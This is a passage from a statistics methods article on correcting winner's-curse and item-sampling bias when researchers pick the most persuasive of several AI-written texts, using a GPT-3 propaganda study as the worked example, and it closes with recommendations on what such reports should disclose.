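Berman and colleagues compared most of these methods and found that the best one depends on what the researcher wants to know. Besides regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best text, they distinguish two versions of the winner's curse. The *selective* winner's curse compares the winner's measured effect with its own true effect, and the *global* one compares it with the true effect of the truly best text. For GPT-3's articles, the earlier estimates of these were 0.7 and 0.4 points, and the difference of 0.3 points was the regret. In general:

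selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

The identity holds because the winner's measured effect appears in both versions of the winner's curse and cancels out. If the survey sometimes picks the wrong text, no single correction can remove both biases, because an estimate that is right on average for the chosen text will be too low for the best available text by the amount of the regret.

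In their main simulations, Berman and colleagues compared two treatments using 20 to 100 participants in total and repeated each setting 20,000 times. They measured the gap between the treatments in standard deviations of individual answers.

| True gap | Least bias for the chosen treatment | Least bias for the best treatment | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
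| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Choosing with all the data |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | Choosing with all the data |

Cross-fitting did best when the treatments were similar, because luck then decides most winners. When one treatment was much better, it nearly always won, so there was little bias to remove and a correction mainly added noise. Correcting the estimate afterward never reduces regret, which depends only on which treatment the researcher picks.

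The gaps in the table don't apply directly to persuasion surveys, which have many more participants, because the relevant measure is the gap relative to the sampling error. With a spread of 7 points, GPT-3's best article on a topic should lead the second best by about 6 points on average, or 1.7 standard errors of the difference. That lead is equivalent to a gap of about 0.33 in a simulation with 100 participants, so cross-fitting is the natural choice for the GPT-3 study.

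Berman and colleagues also ran simulations based on Optimizely, a company whose software tests versions of websites. They assumed that 82% of the versions had no effect, and tested up to ten versions on a total of 5,700 visitors. Cross-fitting again had the least bias with few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. For intervals, Berman and colleagues recommend their own method, which uses a different cutoff when the top scores are close. It stayed accurate with yes-or-no outcomes in small samples, where the hybrid and sample splitting sometimes did not. This is relevant to persuasion studies that report the percentage of readers who agree.

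### Choosing and measuring in one experiment

Researchers who haven't yet run their survey can plan for both choosing the best text and measuring its effect. Choosing accurately requires similar numbers of readers for every text, but measuring the winner precisely requires assigning most readers to the winner and the control condition.

Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, propose a design that balances the two. It begins with a pilot that assigns some participants to each treatment and to the control group. The pilot results give a first estimate of the gap between treatments and of how much individual answers vary. The researcher then divides the remaining participants so as to minimize this sum:

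gap² × probability of choosing the wrong treatment + variance of the winner's estimated effect

The first term matters more when the gap is large, because a wrong choice then has worse consequences. Finally, the researcher combines the data from both stages, picks the treatment with the higher average and subtracts an estimate of the winner's curse from that average. In one illustration with 120 people, a pilot with ten people in each group leads to final groups of 36 people for the control and 24 and 60 for the two treatments.

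Xu, Qian and Gao tried the design on data from a Tennessee experiment on class sizes, repeatedly drawing 1,000 pupils. It identified the same treatment as better as the original study did 98.3% of the time, compared with 95.7% for a design that used the pilot only to choose a treatment and the later pupils only to measure it. The variance of its estimates was also 43% lower.

One test of this bias used a "pseudo-treatment", a group of pupils taken from the control group, so its true effect was zero. When the pseudo-treatment came out best, its estimated effect averaged 1.625 points without the correction and 0.632 with it. The design that kept choosing and measuring separate is unbiased in theory but still showed 0.354, so some of the 0.632 may have a cause other than selection.

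The correction is therefore incomplete, and it assumes that individual answers follow a bell curve. Xu, Qian and Gao worked out the design only for two treatments and a control group, and they describe larger numbers of treatments as harder to compute. A study with three outputs per topic would need an extended design. A simpler plan that needs no new mathematics is to have other people choose the outputs before the test, as Bai and colleagues did.

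### The texts are a sample too

The corrections so far account for chance in who read the texts. Chance also partly determines which texts the model writes. If Goldstein and colleagues had run GPT-3 again with the same prompts, they would have got different articles, and the best of the new three might have been better or worse.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called the underlying mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?*, a 2024 paper on claims about GPT-4, retells a thought experiment Clark used. Two experimenters want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs, and each tests a different random set of words. Each may find a clear difference that holds only for the words in that set. Testing more participants would make each result more certain for those words but would show nothing about other nouns and verbs.

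Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if the conclusion concerns only the items tested, and *random* if those items stand for a larger group. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), items can count as random if the researcher could have used others, even if they weren't drawn strictly at random. A model's outputs fit this description unusually well because the software does draw them at random. Haase and colleagues describe judging a prompt by one output as a similar error.

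In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments and found that ignoring the variation between items could, in extreme cases, raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended rate.

#### Six topics with three texts each

The effect on the margin of error is large for the GPT-3 study. If, as before, each article has 390 readers and the true scores of articles on the same topic have a standard deviation of 7 points, for both human and GPT-3 texts, then sampling error raises the standard deviation of a single article's measured score to about 7.4 points.

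On one topic, the average of three GPT-3 articles has a standard deviation of 7.4/√3, or 4.3 points, and the single original has a standard deviation of 7.4 points. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and averaging over six topics reduces this to 3.5. Because the researcher must estimate this variation from only six differences, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a margin of 9 points.

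| GPT-3 articles (edited prompts) | Lead over the originals | Margin if only readers vary | Margin if texts vary too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | −1.0 | ±2.3 | ±9.0 |
| Best of three on each topic | +5.3 | ±2.8 | ±9.7 |

The narrower margins apply to these particular articles. Someone planning to publish the six winners has good evidence that they persuade more than the six originals, even after subtracting about 0.7 points for luck. For a general claim about GPT-3 and human propagandists, the wider margins apply, and the data are compatible with anything from a best-of-three deficit of 4 points to a lead of 15.

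These margins could be too wide if the human articles varied less than GPT-3's. They could also be too narrow, because GPT-3's advantage may differ between topics. A researcher with the data can avoid these assumptions by calculating the difference between GPT-3 and the original article on each topic, then analyzing those six differences. A *mixed-effects model*, which separately estimates the variation between readers, texts and topics, uses the data more fully but works well only with more than six topics.

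Recruiting more readers would barely help. Even with unlimited readers, the standard error for all outputs would fall from 3.5 to 3.3 points. If the study had spread the same number of readers across 24 topics, with about 98 readers per article, the margin of error for all outputs would have shrunk from 9 points to about 4.

With only 98 readers per article, however, the winner's curse would be worse. Luck would add about 2.5 points to the best-of-three score instead of 0.7, and adding topics wouldn't remove that bias. A study with many topics and few readers per text therefore needs cross-fitting more than the GPT-3 study did, but it would allow a much firmer conclusion about the model.

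### What to disclose

Readers can correct or reinterpret a best-of-n result only if they know how the researchers produced it. A report should give:

- **The number of outputs.** This means n for each topic and the total, with dropped texts included.
- **Every filter, in order.** For each filter, the report should say how many texts it removed and whether it used form, content or readers' answers.
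- **Who or what made the choice.** If people chose, readers need to know whether they had seen any scores. If a survey chose, they need to know whether the same answers produced the reported effect.
- **The average of all outputs beside that of the best.** The two figures should appear together wherever the result does, including in the abstract and any policy brief, with the same rule applied to the human texts if possible.
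- **Whether the researchers fixed the rule in advance.** A dated plan should name the selection rule, the correction and, if they split the readers, how they will do it.

Publishing each text with its score and number of readers would let other people check the first four items and try their own corrections.

Nobody can recover the last item from the data. Suppose researchers try a content filter, a best-of-two rule and a best-of-three rule, and report whichever gives the largest lead. They have then selected on the outcome twice, first among texts and then among rules. The methods above take the rule as given, so they would correct for the choice of text but not for the choice of rule. Only a second test on new readers would remove both biases.
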